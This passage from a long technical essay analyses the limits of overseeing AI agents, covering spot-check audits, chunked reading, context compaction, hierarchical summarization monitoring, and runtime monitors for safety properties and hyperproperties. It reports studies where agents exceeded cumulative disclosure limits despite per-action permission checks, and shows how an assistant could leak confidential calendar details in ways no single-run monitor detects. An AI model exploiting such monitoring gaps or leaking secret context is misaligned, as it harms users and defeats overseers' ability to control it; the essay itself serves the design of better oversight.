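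This works in general because planar graphs can be broken into small pieces with relatively few cuts. For example, a square grid of any size can be split into blocks of 400 nodes by cutting about one link for every ten nodes. A family of graphs is hyperfinite if, for any small share of links cut, there is a limit on piece size that every graph in the family can meet, however large the graph. The tester samples neighbourhoods and checks whether their frequencies could come from a graph that can be broken up this way. If they could not, it rejects the graph. If they could, most of the graph's structure lies within small pieces. When the graph is far from planar, many of those pieces must be non-planar, so random sampling will find one.

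Benjamini and colleagues say their method needs a rather large number of queries. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Testing Graph Properties in the Bounded-Degree Graph Model*, reviews a later planarity tester whose running time grows only quasi-polynomially in 1/ε.

The same structure can make hard properties easy to test. Benjamini and colleagues cite a theorem that covers every property that survives deleting nodes, such as being bipartite or 3-colourable. If the tester knows in advance that the graph is non-expanding, which roughly means that few links hold its parts together, it can test any such property with a number of queries that doesn't depend on n. A codebase might qualify if it is made of small modules with few links between them, but might not if everything in it depends on everything else. If it does qualify, spot checks of whole modules would find widespread inconsistencies.

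The table compares how much reading each test needs. The figures for a million nodes ignore constant factors, which do not affect the growth rates in the last column.

| Property | Queries needed | For n = 1,000,000 | If n grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No piece is bad by itself | About 3/ε | 300 for ε = 1% | No change |
| Planar | Depends only on ε and d | The same as for any n | No change |
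| Bipartite | About √n | 1,000 | 10 times as many |
| No directed cycles, forward links only | At least n^0.9, for some ε | 250,000 | At least 63 times as many |
| 3-colourable | Proportional to n | A fixed share of the graph | 100 times as many |

### Planning follow-up checks

An auditor looking for files that are bad by themselves can choose the whole sample in advance. To find faults that appear only in combination, the auditor has to follow links, and each answer determines where to look next. We can measure such an audit by its number of rounds, where a round is a batch of lookups chosen before any of their answers arrive.

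*Testing Bipartiteness in Logarithmic Rounds* (Fei and Rubinfeld, 2026) shows that Goldreich and Ron's tester works with on the order of √n walks of about log n steps each, whereas the original analysis needed about (log n)⁶ steps. All the walks can advance together, so the number of rounds is also about log n. The constants in the proof are so large that, for ε = 0.1 and a million nodes, it uses 90 billion walks from each starting node. Reading the whole graph would take far less work. The result is more useful as a guide to how the number of rounds grows with n.

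Using fewer rounds is also hard. *Near-Optimal Space Lower Bounds for Streaming CSPs* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) shows that a reader who goes through all the links several times in a fixed order needs memory nearly proportional to n to test bipartiteness if the number of passes grows more slowly than log n. This bound extends to audits because the reader can imitate an auditor by using a pass or two for each round and writing down the answers. An audit with few rounds and few lookups would therefore let the reader test bipartiteness with few passes and little memory, which the bound rules out. So an audit with far fewer than log n rounds has to look up nearly everything in the worst case.

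For a million pieces, log n is about 20, so an auditor who expects faults of this kind should plan for a long series of follow-ups. One large batch of lookups, even with one round of follow-ups, would be a poor substitute.

### Forgiving small blemishes

Large pieces of work nearly always have some faults, so an auditor may want to pass work that is nearly right. According to *Exponential Quantum Advantage in Testing Fourier Dimensionality* (2026), Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced tolerant testing because accepting only perfect objects was unrealistic. A tolerant tester must accept any object within a small distance of the property and reject any object beyond a larger distance.

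When each fault is visible in a single piece, an auditor needs only a larger sample to tell similar fault rates apart. To tell a fault rate of 1% from one of 2%, the auditor can open 2,000 files and reject the work if 30 or more are bad. This test gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time in either case.

Tolerance is harder to achieve when faults appear only in combination. A tolerant tester must accept graphs that are close to bipartite, and these may still have odd cycles, so finding one is not enough to reject a graph. Yoshida (2026), in *Tolerant Testing for Bipartiteness and Unique Games*, instead measures how often two walks from the same start give different labels to the node where they both end. This measure becomes unreliable if too many links are bad. With 1% of links bad, a walk of 20 steps crosses at least one of them about 18% of the time, and larger graphs need longer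 walks. His tester uses about √n queries on sparse graphs, but the share of bad links it can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. To tolerate any fixed share, a tester needs at least n^(1/2+δ) queries for some δ > 0.

Testing for directed cycles takes even more queries. Yoshida (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model*, proves that for some fixed pair of thresholds, distinguishing graphs that are nearly free of cycles from graphs that are far from cycle-free takes a number of queries proportional to n. An auditor who can follow citations only forwards and is willing to overlook a few circular ones may therefore have to read a fixed share of the work, however large the work is.

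### Which audits spot checks support

Random checks work well for estimating rates, such as the share of an agent's code changes that lack a required test. They can also detect large departures from a global property, if the work has a helpful structure or the auditor can make enough queries. In both cases the guarantee depends on the number of faults, not their severity, so a deleted backup among 10,000 actions counts the same as a misspelt comment.

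Spot checks will eventually expose a habit, even a rare one. If an agent takes one harmful action in every 10,000 and the auditor checks 300 from each batch, the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one within 100 batches. On average, though, the first catch comes in the 33rd batch, after 32 harmful actions have gone unnoticed. This may be acceptable for minor violations, but not if one action can be catastrophic. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean checks, and the rate still might not be zero.

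An auditor can do better by checking riskier actions more often. If only 200 of the 10,000 actions involve privileged credentials, reading all 200 will find any misuse among them that a reader can recognise from a single action. The guarantee then depends on whether those 200 include every action that could do serious harm.

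## Can work read in separate chunks be judged as a whole?

An overseer can read all of a work that is too long for its context window by splitting it into chunks. Unlike a spot check, this finds every fault that a reader can recognise within a single chunk, however rare. Whether the readers can also judge the work as a whole depends on what information passes between the chunks, which may be only a verdict on each chunk, or a score, notes, or the chunks themselves.

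### Verdicts only

Suppose an overseer cuts the 1,000-step circular argument into 48 chunks of at most 21 steps, gives each chunk to a different reader, and rejects the argument if any reader rejects. This is local decision with fewer windows, and it has the same limits because the nodes of a network can imitate the readers. Each node looks 20 links in both directions, finds every window of at most 21 steps that contains it, and rejects if a reader would reject any of those windows. If the readers approve every sound argument wherever the cuts fall, the nodes do too. If a reader rejects an unsound argument, the nodes in that reader's chunk also reject it. Any property that the readers can judge correctly therefore belongs to LD(20), the class of properties that nodes can decide from 20 links away. Freedom from cycles is not in LD(20), so the readers cannot judge it correctly.

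The proof requires that the readers don't know where in the work their chunk comes from. But the overseer makes the cuts, so it can number the chunks, and it can trust its own numbers more than the author's. If the rules also require each step to rest only on earlier steps, the first reader will object that step 1 rests on a later one. Such a rule suits a proof, but not a program in which functions may call each other in any order.

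Readers of separate chunks also miss ordinary faults where one chunk ends and the next begins. In a chain of 1,000 steps, 47 of the 999 links join steps in different chunks, so no reader checks those inferences. If neighbouring chunks share one step, some reader sees both ends of every link, and this takes only two more chunks. An overlap of k steps guarantees that every stretch of k + 1 steps appears whole in some chunk, but longer stretches may still be split. An overlap of 10 nearly doubles the reading, to 90 chunks, and lets readers catch faults that span up to 11 consecutive steps.

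A chunk can combine pieces from anywhere in the work, so an overseer could catch any contradiction between two pieces by making sure that every pair appears together in some chunk. But 1,000 pieces form 499,500 pairs and a chunk of 21 contains only 210, so this takes at least 2,379 chunks, about 50 times as much reading as a single pass. Covering every group of three takes at least 124,938 chunks. The circular argument would pass even if readers saw every possible set of 21 steps, because each set leaves out two neighbouring steps, and rewriting only those two could make the argument sound.

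Real data does contain faults that no pairwise check can reveal. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes three agents that record the length of one beam in different units. If one conversion uses 25 millimetres to the inch instead of 25.4, each conversion can still be reversed exactly, but a length of 1 metre becomes 1.016 metres after going through all three. Heng, of the company Tote AI, also examined 45 public networks of ontology alignments, which match the terms of one vocabulary to those of another. In 23 of them, chains of matches merge terms that should stay distinct, although every pairwise check passes. When AI agents with split views merged such networks, they left hidden faults of this kind in 9 of 40 cases. The pairwise check flagged none of the nine, and a check of the whole network removed them all.

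### Scores

A reader can report how likely it thinks a fault is, instead of a yes or no. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, investigate when such reports are enough. In their simplest example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it sees. Because the reports never change, no formula for combining them can show whether the connectors match, but comparing the two connector types would.

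Chu and Shen then tested language models on a version that also included capacity and temperature. This gave 64 combinations of order and product, and they used 60 of them. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final reader gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better calibration would not have helped them. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining probabilities, since it is right for 46 of the 64 combinations.

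Scores are enough when each reader has independent evidence about the same hidden fact. In another of their tasks, three agents each see a sensor reading that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty. The correct way to combine n reports P₁, …, Pₙ is

logit P = logit P₁ + … + logit Pₙ − (n − 1) logit P₀,

where logit p means log(p / (1 − p)) and P₀ is the probability based on what everyone knows. The last term prevents the shared information from counting n times. If a fault is initially as likely as not and all three sensors indicate one, each agent reports 70% and the formula gives 93%. An average would give only 70%. With two of the models, the formula recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

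The same distinction should apply to suspicion scores for chunks of work, although the tests used small artificial tasks. If an author who cheats in one chunk tends to cheat in others, the scores are like sensor readings, and many mildly suspicious chunks can add up to strong evidence. If the fault is a mismatch between two innocent-looking chunks, both chunks deserve low scores, and any combination of those scores will also be low. Chu and Shen measure the loss by comparing the best possible prediction from exact scores with the best possible from all the evidence. For the two connectors, the loss is one bit, which is all there was to learn. In a graded series of nine tasks, the penalty they measured for their larger model was within 0.03 bits of the predicted loss.

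### Asking before answering

Forwarding every fact solves the connector problem, but a long work contains too many facts for that. Chu and Shen's lookup task shows why the order of messages matters. One agent holds a manual with a yes-or-no service decision for each of K error codes, and another knows which code has come up. Their messages can total at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the final reader was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent named the code first, the reader was right in all 100. If everyone knew the code from the start, the reader was right in all 100 cases with either method.

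Naming one of K codes takes about log₂ K bits, and the reply takes one more. For a manual with 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits in total instead of 1,024.

A more compact message can remove this advantage. When Chu and Shen packed the manual into hexadecimal digits, all 64 entries fitted within the limit and both methods were right in all 50 cases. With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the whole manual still reached the reader, but the reader found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases until it got more room to reason. Asking first can also go wrong. One smaller model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with this method than without it.

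### Notes carried forward

A single reader can also go through the chunks in order and carry notes from one to the next, in which case the locality bounds don't apply. For the circular argument, the notes need only one bit, which records whether any step so far was a starting premise. The reader's limit is how much the notes can hold.

Suppose the first chunk answers K independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of K functions checks the user's permissions. A later chunk makes one of these answers matter, but the reader can't know in advance which one. There are 2ᴷ possible sets of answers, and notes of fewer than K bits can take fewer than 2ᴷ forms, so two first chunks with different answers must lead to the same notes. If the later chunk depends on a question where the two differ, the reader gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The notes therefore need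 at least K bits. This is another indistinguishability argument, with notes in place of views.

Allowing some errors helps only a little. A reader who may be wrong 10% of the time still needs about 0.53K bits, because a guess that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents in *Context Compaction Theory*. When an agent's record of its work outgrows its context window, the agent usually replaces the record with a summary, a step called context compaction. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of later questions is exactly as long as the shortest message in a one-way communication problem. In that problem, one party holds the data, the other holds the question, and only the first may send a message. The proof is brief because the two problems are the same, with the summariser as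 the sender and the later model call as the receiver.

One of their examples is a security check. An agent scans a repository, notes which outside packages it uses, and must later say whether any of them appears on a list of vulnerable packages. The list could name any package, so a summary that always allows a correct answer must identify every package the repository uses. If the repository uses 1,000 of a million possible packages, the summary needs at least 10,000 bits, which is not much shorter than a list of the names.

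10,000 bits is small compared with a modern context window. The answers to many questions that an overseer might foresee would fit easily, at one bit each. But a model may fall far short of the theoretical optimum. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether given items were on the list. After compaction, the answers were hardly better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors at the same size. Such a filter needs about 18 kilobytes to hold 15,000 items with a 1% false-alarm rate. A control experiment showed that the information was lost during compaction.

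The theorem assumes that whoever chooses the question has not seen the notes. An author who could read a reviewer's notes might place a fault where the notes have a gap, and Tirmazi and colleagues do not establish how much longer the notes would then have to be. They also consider only one round of summarising, but further rounds can only lose more information. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) covers the same trade-off between size and error for every kind of compact memory in language models, including an agent's store of notes.

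An overseer who keeps the original record can avoid the bound by rereading the record after learning the question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that re-summarising 800,000 tokens with the model Claude Fable 5 would cost $13, of which $8 is for reading. That is too much for an agent to spend at every step, but an overseer with one serious question could easily afford the reading.

### Cheap notes and costly notes

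A reader can answer some questions about the whole with almost no notes, even when isolated readers would need to see a distance proportional to n. It can find out whether the number of marked pieces is odd by flipping one bit at each mark, and check that there is at most one leader by keeping a count that stops at two.

Checking that everything connects is much harder. Suppose a reader goes through the links of a plan in arbitrary order and wants to know whether every task connects to the original request. The reader can keep each link that joins two groups not yet connected and ignore the rest, storing at most n − 1 links, which takes on the order of n log n bits.

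No reader can manage with much less memory, as the lookup argument shows. Suppose the first half of the plan links some of K tasks directly to the request, and the second half links the request to a coordinator and the coordinator to every task except one. The omitted task is connected to the rest only if the first half linked it to the request. The reader doesn't know in advance which task will be omitted, so it must remember for each of the K tasks whether the first half linked it to the request.

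Zhang (2026), in *Settling Nondeterministic Communication Complexity of Graph Connectivity*, proves stronger bounds. If two parties each hold half of a graph's links and exchange r messages, they must send on the order of (n log n)/r bits in total to decide whether the graph is connected, even if they are allowed a small constant chance of error. A reader who makes p passes over the work carries its notes between the halves about 2p times, so the notes must hold on the order of (n log n)/p² bits. A few extra passes therefore make little difference when n is large. Zhang extends the result to several other properties, such as whether a graph is bipartite, planar or free of cycles.

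One bit was enough to expose the circular argument because that argument was a single chain. Arguments usually branch, which changes how much the reader must remember. Suppose claim A rests on claim B, and some of K other claims rest on A. Much later, the reader learns that B rests on one of those K claims. The argument is circular if that claim rests on A, so the reader must again have remembered K answers, namely whether each of the K claims rests on A. *When Distributed Computation is Communication Expensive* (2013) uses nearly the same construction for undirected links divided among several sites.

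*Vertex Ordering Problems in Directed Graph Streams* (Chakrabarti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reader who makes p passes needs roughly n^(1+1/p) bits to detect directed cycles, even if the links arrive in random order. With one pass, that is about n² bits, nearly enough to store every possible link. This bound matters only for densely linked work. If each of 1,000 steps depends on three others, a reader can list all the links in about 30,000 bits.

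The table shows what a reader who makes one pass must carry. The last two figures ignore constant factors.

| Question about the whole | Notes needed | For 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of marked pieces odd? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Does a single chain have a starting premise? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is there at most one leader? | A count that stops at two | 2 bits |
| Do the links connect everything? | About n log n bits | 10,000 bits |
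| Is there a directed cycle among dense links? | About n² bits | 1,000,000 bits |

### Parallel readers with a coordinator

Reading chunks one after another is slow, so many systems give them to parallel readers that report to a coordinator. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) calculate how much such readers must communicate. They model each reader as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and divide an input of length N equally among w readers. They find that the amount of communication required depends on the task.

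In a recall task, the readers look for one entry that answers a known question. Each reader searches its own chunk, and only the one that finds the entry reports it, so the amount of communication stays constant however many readers there are.

In state tracking, the readers must work out the result of a long series of changes, such as whether a setting that an agent keeps toggling ends up on or off. Each reader finds the overall effect of its chunk, and neighbours combine their results in pairs. The number of messages grows in proportion to w, while the time falls from about N to about N/w + log w. But a reader doesn't know the state in which its chunk begins, so it must report what the chunk does to every possible starting state. For one toggled setting, this takes a single bit. For 20 settings that can affect each other, there are about a million starting states, and a complete report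 could be longer than the chunk.

In k-hop reasoning, the answer depends on k facts that must be found in order, such as who approved a payment and then who hired that person. Each fact may be in a different chunk, and a reader can't look for one until someone has found the one before it. The number of messages and the time therefore both grow with k, and adding readers doesn't reduce the time.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions with two Llama 3 models. They compared the communicating readers with a majority vote among several runs that each read the whole input. In recall, the vote became less accurate as the text grew longer, but the communicating readers did not. In deciding whether a string contained an odd number of ones, combining results in pairs beat the other methods, especially on long strings. In k-hop reasoning, asking for one fact at a time generally beat the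 vote, and the lead grew with the number of hops. With four hops, the vote sometimes did better, perhaps because each round of questions adds another chance of error.

The coordinator has a limited window too. If it can hold 21 reports, each on a chunk of 21 pieces, the system covers only 441 pieces. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest a cascade, in which intermediate readers condense the reports before passing them up. With three levels of 21, the system would cover 9,261 pieces, if a report on a large part of the work can be as short as a report on a small part.

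For some questions, whether the work can be judged from separate chunks depends on where the overseer cuts it. If the question is whether all the pieces of the work are connected, the report on a chunk only has to list which pieces with links leaving the chunk are connected to each other inside it, and whether any group of pieces has no link out. The report's length then depends on how many pieces have links leaving the chunk. For a codebase made of nearly separate modules, the reports can be short if the overseer cuts between modules, but they might have to be longer if the overseer cuts every 500 lines.

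The coordinator can even reconstruct the links of some works from very short reports. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud describe how a whole planar network can be rebuilt from one message of about log n bits per node. For a network without cycles, each node only needs to post its number of neighbours and the sum of their names, treated as numbers. If a node has only one neighbour, the sum is that neighbour's name. The coordinator records this link, removes the node, updates the neighbour's count and sum, and repeats. If it runs out of nodes with a single neighbour while links remain, the network has a cycle. In the circular argument, this happens immediately, because every step has two neighbours.

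This method ignores the direction of the links, so it would also flag a sound argument in which two steps share a premise and jointly support a conclusion. An overseer who expects such arguments would have to collect each link's direction too.

None of these exchanges can supply a fact that no reader has seen. Heng proves that agents who only talk among themselves cannot distinguish two situations if each agent observes the same thing in both. In an accompanying test, a model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the decisive event. When the event was hidden, the model solved only 12 to 17 using longer reasoning, votes or separate roles, and chance would give about 13. Parallel readers should therefore cover the whole work between them before relying much on discussion.

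### Passing the pieces around

Readers could also send each other the pieces themselves. This arrangement is known as massively parallel computation, in which many machines, each too small to hold the whole input, exchange data in synchronous rounds. Any machine can contact any other, so distance in the graph no longer matters. But in each round, a machine can send and receive only about as much as it can store. In the most demanding version, each machine's memory grows as n^α, where n is the number of pieces and α is below 1. With a million pieces and α = 1/2, each machine would hold about 1,000.

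Such machines can find the circular argument quickly. Each step has a reader that knows which earlier step it relies on. In the first round, each reader gets this information from the reader of that earlier step, and so can identify the step two links back. In the second round, it gets the same information from the reader two links back, and can identify the step four links back. The distance doubles each round, so after ten rounds it exceeds 1,000 links. By then every reader would have reached the starting premise if the chain were sound, but in the circle none has. No reader needs to hold more than a few steps at once, although a reader with a fixed view would need to see 999 of them.

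The same doubling can compress many algorithms that take D rounds in the LOCAL model to about log D rounds, if the growing views fit in memory. *Conditional Hardness Results for Massively Parallel Computation from Distributed Lower Bounds* (Ghaffari, Kuhn and Uitto, 2019) shows that this is nearly the best possible for many problems, because a LOCAL lower bound of D rounds becomes a lower bound of about log D rounds. The result assumes an unproved conjecture that these machines need on the order of log n rounds to distinguish one cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes.

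Ghaffari and colleagues show that if an algorithm beat log D rounds, some node's output would depend on information more than D links away. They use this dependence to build a fast test of whether two nodes are connected, but the conjecture rules out such a fast test. For example, the LOCAL bound of about √(log n / log log n) rounds for finding a maximal independent set becomes a bound of about log log n rounds.

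This transfer covers only component-stable algorithms, in which the output for one connected part of the graph does not depend on the others. Ghaffari and colleagues believed that almost every known algorithm had this property or could easily be modified to have it. In *Component Stability in Low-Space Massively Parallel Computation*, Czumaj, Davies and Parter (2021) repaired gaps in the argument, but also found algorithms outside this class that beat the bounds. One of them finds a large set of nodes with no links between them. A simple random method for finding such a set succeeds only some of the time, so the machines run about log n copies of it in parallel and agree on one that worked. This takes a constant number of rounds, but the choice depends on the entire graph, so the algorithm is not component-stable.

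According to *Deterministic Distance Approximation in MPC via Improved Hitting Sets* (2026), one machine with memory nearly proportional to n is also enough to get around the conditional bounds, even if all the others are small. In oversight, this machine would correspond to a coordinator with room for a short entry about every piece, but not for the pieces themselves.

The conjecture was still open in June 2026, when that paper appeared. A proof may be far off. Roughgarden and others showed, as Ghaffari and colleagues recount, that any lower bound of this type that grows with n would also settle a major open question about circuits. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) cites a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some problems solvable with very little memory take at least on the order of log n rounds on these machines.

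Even if the conjecture is true, it would limit oversight only mildly. A million pieces would take about 20 rounds, which is practical if the readers are language models. Getting every reader to pass on the right piece accurately each time is harder. In the test for circular arguments, a single wrong answer can send later questions to the wrong place.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses a cascade of reports to monitor how people use its models to operate computers. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain that classifiers that score each interaction have trouble detecting harms that appear only in aggregate. They give the example of a request to click a button on a website, which could be part of a software test or one of thousands of clicks that defraud an advertiser.

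In their system, a model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries in one context window and writes a report on the overall pattern, usually across a single user's interactions. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

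The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although the instructions had not specifically described this kind of misuse. Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. A report on many interactions can expose repeated activity like this spam.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team also compared summaries with the original interactions, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. If that completeness rate held for a user with 300 interactions, about six summaries would lack something important. The gaps would hardly matter for a click farm, where hundreds of other summaries show the same pattern, but they could matter a great deal if one of the six omitted the only harmful action.

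This comparison can also miss important omissions, because the raters checked each summary only against its own interaction. Suppose one interaction sets up a payment account and another, a week later, changes the name on an invoice. Both summaries might seem complete while leaving out the account number that connects them. Nobody could tell that the number mattered without seeing both interactions, just as the importance of the connector types depended on what another reader had seen.

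The bound on notes applies to these summaries too. A summary of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 5,000 bits, and ordinary prose carries much less. It cannot preserve the answers to more than about 5,000 independent yes-or-no questions about an interaction a thousand times its length. The system partly avoids this problem by specifying in advance which harms the summariser should look for, much like the version of the lookup task in which everyone had the error code from the start.

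For harms that nobody anticipated, the citations are more useful because they let a reviewer check the original record. But a reviewer who follows them only when a report looks worrying will miss a detail whose omission made the report look harmless. An overseer could reduce this risk with a second pass. The coordinator would use the first reports to write specific questions, such as which account received each payment, and the readers would answer them from the original interactions.

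## What does a monitor miss if it judges one step or one run at a time?

Rereading the record helps an overseer find out what an AI agent did, but it doesn't help stop the agent. To prevent harm, a monitor has to judge each action before it takes effect. A run is everything the agent does on one task from start to finish, and the monitor's guarantees depend on how much of the run it sees.

| Monitor | What it sees | A rule it can check | A rule it can't check |
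|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action | One proposed action | Never email a blocked address | Never send anyone more than $1,000 in total |
| Running | All actions so far | Never send anyone more than $1,000 in total | A confirmation eventually follows every payment |
| End-of-run | One finished run | A confirmation followed every payment | The meeting times offered don't depend on confidential calendar entries |
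| Cross-run | Several runs | The meeting times offered don't depend on confidential calendar entries | The average response time over all future runs stays under a second |

### One action at a time

Permission prompts and many tool guards are single-action monitors. The agent proposes an action, and a person or program approves or blocks it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a payments assistant that must not send any recipient more than a fixed total in a day. If the limit is $1,000 and the assistant sends someone $200 six times in one day, the sixth transfer breaks the rule. A monitor that sees only the proposed transfer can't distinguish the sixth from the first, so it must treat them alike. This is the indistinguishability argument again, with single actions as the views. To enforce the limit, the monitor needs to keep only one counter per recipient.

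Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested how often an agent breaks a cumulative rule of this kind. They gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Every action passed its own permission check, yet the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the gap in monitoring does harm only with some agents.

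### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a program step by step and can intervene only by halting it. A safety property forbids certain events, and any run that breaks it does so within finitely many steps, and no later step can repair the violation.

The proof follows from three limits on such a monitor. It judges one run at a time, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates independently of other runs. It has access only to the steps so far, and the run might end at any moment, so it must reject a beginning that breaks the rule even if later steps could fix it. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

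One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this with one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. Ray proves a matching result for AI agents. If a monitor can reliably recognise the features of an action that a rule mentions, it can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track, and it never has to block a compliant action.

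Ray's example of a rule outside this class is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A later step could still supply a missing confirmation, so a monitor can't conclude from an unfinished run that the agent has broken the rule. Blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed it, and halting the run after the payment would prevent the confirmation. A monitor could enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation was ready, but here the payment takes effect immediately.

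A deadline turns the promise into a safety property, since anyone can see at the deadline that the confirmation is missing. Whether a monitor can enforce the deadline depends on how the rule measures time, as Schneider points out for a similar rule about access to a resource. If the limit is ten steps, the monitor can halt the program before the eleventh. The program then never breaks the rule, although the customer still gets no confirmation. If the limit is ten seconds, time keeps passing after the program halts, so halting it can't prevent the violation.

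An end-of-run monitor can check whether each payment has its confirmation. OpenAI likewise reviews its coding agents after each session. These reviews come too late to prevent a mistake, but someone may still be able to correct it.

This also requires the run to end. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers programs that may run forever. Watching such a program can prove that it has done something forbidden, but not that it never will. Watching also can't prove that the program will answer every request, or that it will leave one unanswered. A time limit makes all these questions decidable. But the paper proves that any checker that is always correct must take nearly the whole limit on some programs, so for those it saves almost no time compared with running the program.

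### Rules that no single run can break

Pandey and colleagues describe a calendar assistant scheduling a team meeting. It may share when the user is free or busy, but not why. In one situation, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both situations, so each offer is acceptable on its own. But if the assistant doesn't choose at random, its choice depended on the hidden reason, and someone who knows its habits could learn about the interview from the offer.

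The purpose rule forbids this dependence. It requires that for any two runs t and t′,

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the request and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, here the full calendar. D picks out the part of that context the assistant may use, the free and busy times. obs(t) is the assistant's disclosure, and α picks out the parts of it that matter, such as the slots offered. In words, if two runs have the same request and the same free times, the assistant must offer the same slots.

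This rule is a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines an ordinary property as a set of permitted runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, and a system has it if the set of all its possible runs is one of those sets.

Removing runs can therefore break a hyperproperty, though it can't break an ordinary property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing. But if we remove every run in which the output differs from the secret, the output always reveals the secret. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* that an attacker may also learn something from the fact that a system has stopped. If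 a monitor halted the calendar assistant only when the hidden entry was an interview, the missing reply would reveal the interview.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which judges single runs and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of the purpose rule. For any run, there is a possible agent that produces only that run. This agent complies with the rule, because its run is compared only with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. A monitor without false alarms must therefore accept the run. Since this is true of every run, the monitor accepts all of them.

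The proof applies to any monitor, however capable, but it assumes that the monitor knows nothing about how the agent would behave in other situations. Schneider therefore excludes compilers and theorem provers from his result, since they analyse a program's code and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs. The proof also defines false alarms strictly. If the assistant wrote in its log that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview, an overseer would have good reason to investigate, but the definition would still count the alarm as false. The result is therefore most worrying when the log contains no hint of the agent's reasons.

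Hyperproperties also arise where nobody is hiding anything. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) considers running a security test twice on the same agent, changing only the hash seed, a technical setting that should not affect the result. If the verdict changes, it depended on the seed, and neither run alone could have shown this.

### How this differs from the bound on local views

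The proof about single runs, like the proof about the circular argument, relies on indistinguishability. Every run of the leaking assistant could also come from an assistant that doesn't leak. The comparison between the two proofs is an interpretation, and neither theorem depends on it.

The remedies differ, however. In the LOCAL model, a local check misses how distant parts of one graph relate, so a radius proportional to n is always enough. An end-of-run monitor already sees the calendar assistant's whole run, but it still can't detect the leak, because that requires comparing the run with a second one in which the hidden entry is different. The second run may not exist, and nobody knows what the assistant would have offered in it until someone tries it.

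Putting both runs into one window solves this problem. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if at most k runs, each cut off after finitely many steps, are enough to prove any violation. The purpose rule is 2-safety. They prove that one can check any k-safety rule by running k copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary safety property of the combination.

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with both kinds of window. Each model saw ten versions of the calendar example, three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30, compared with 1 of 30 in a harmless control. All nine reliably blocked an openly forbidden action. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all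 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

The failures with single actions are unsurprising, since no action in the examples is wrong by itself. The improvement with pairs shows that most of these models can use the second run. But Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flag harmless pairs, so the test doesn't show how well the models distinguish harmless pairs from harmful ones.

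### Rules about a whole population

Some rules involve far more than two runs. An example from lending comes from de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin files, meaning sparse credit records, so the bank's estimates for it are less certain. Leaving aside random noise, each automated component at the bank computes

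score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

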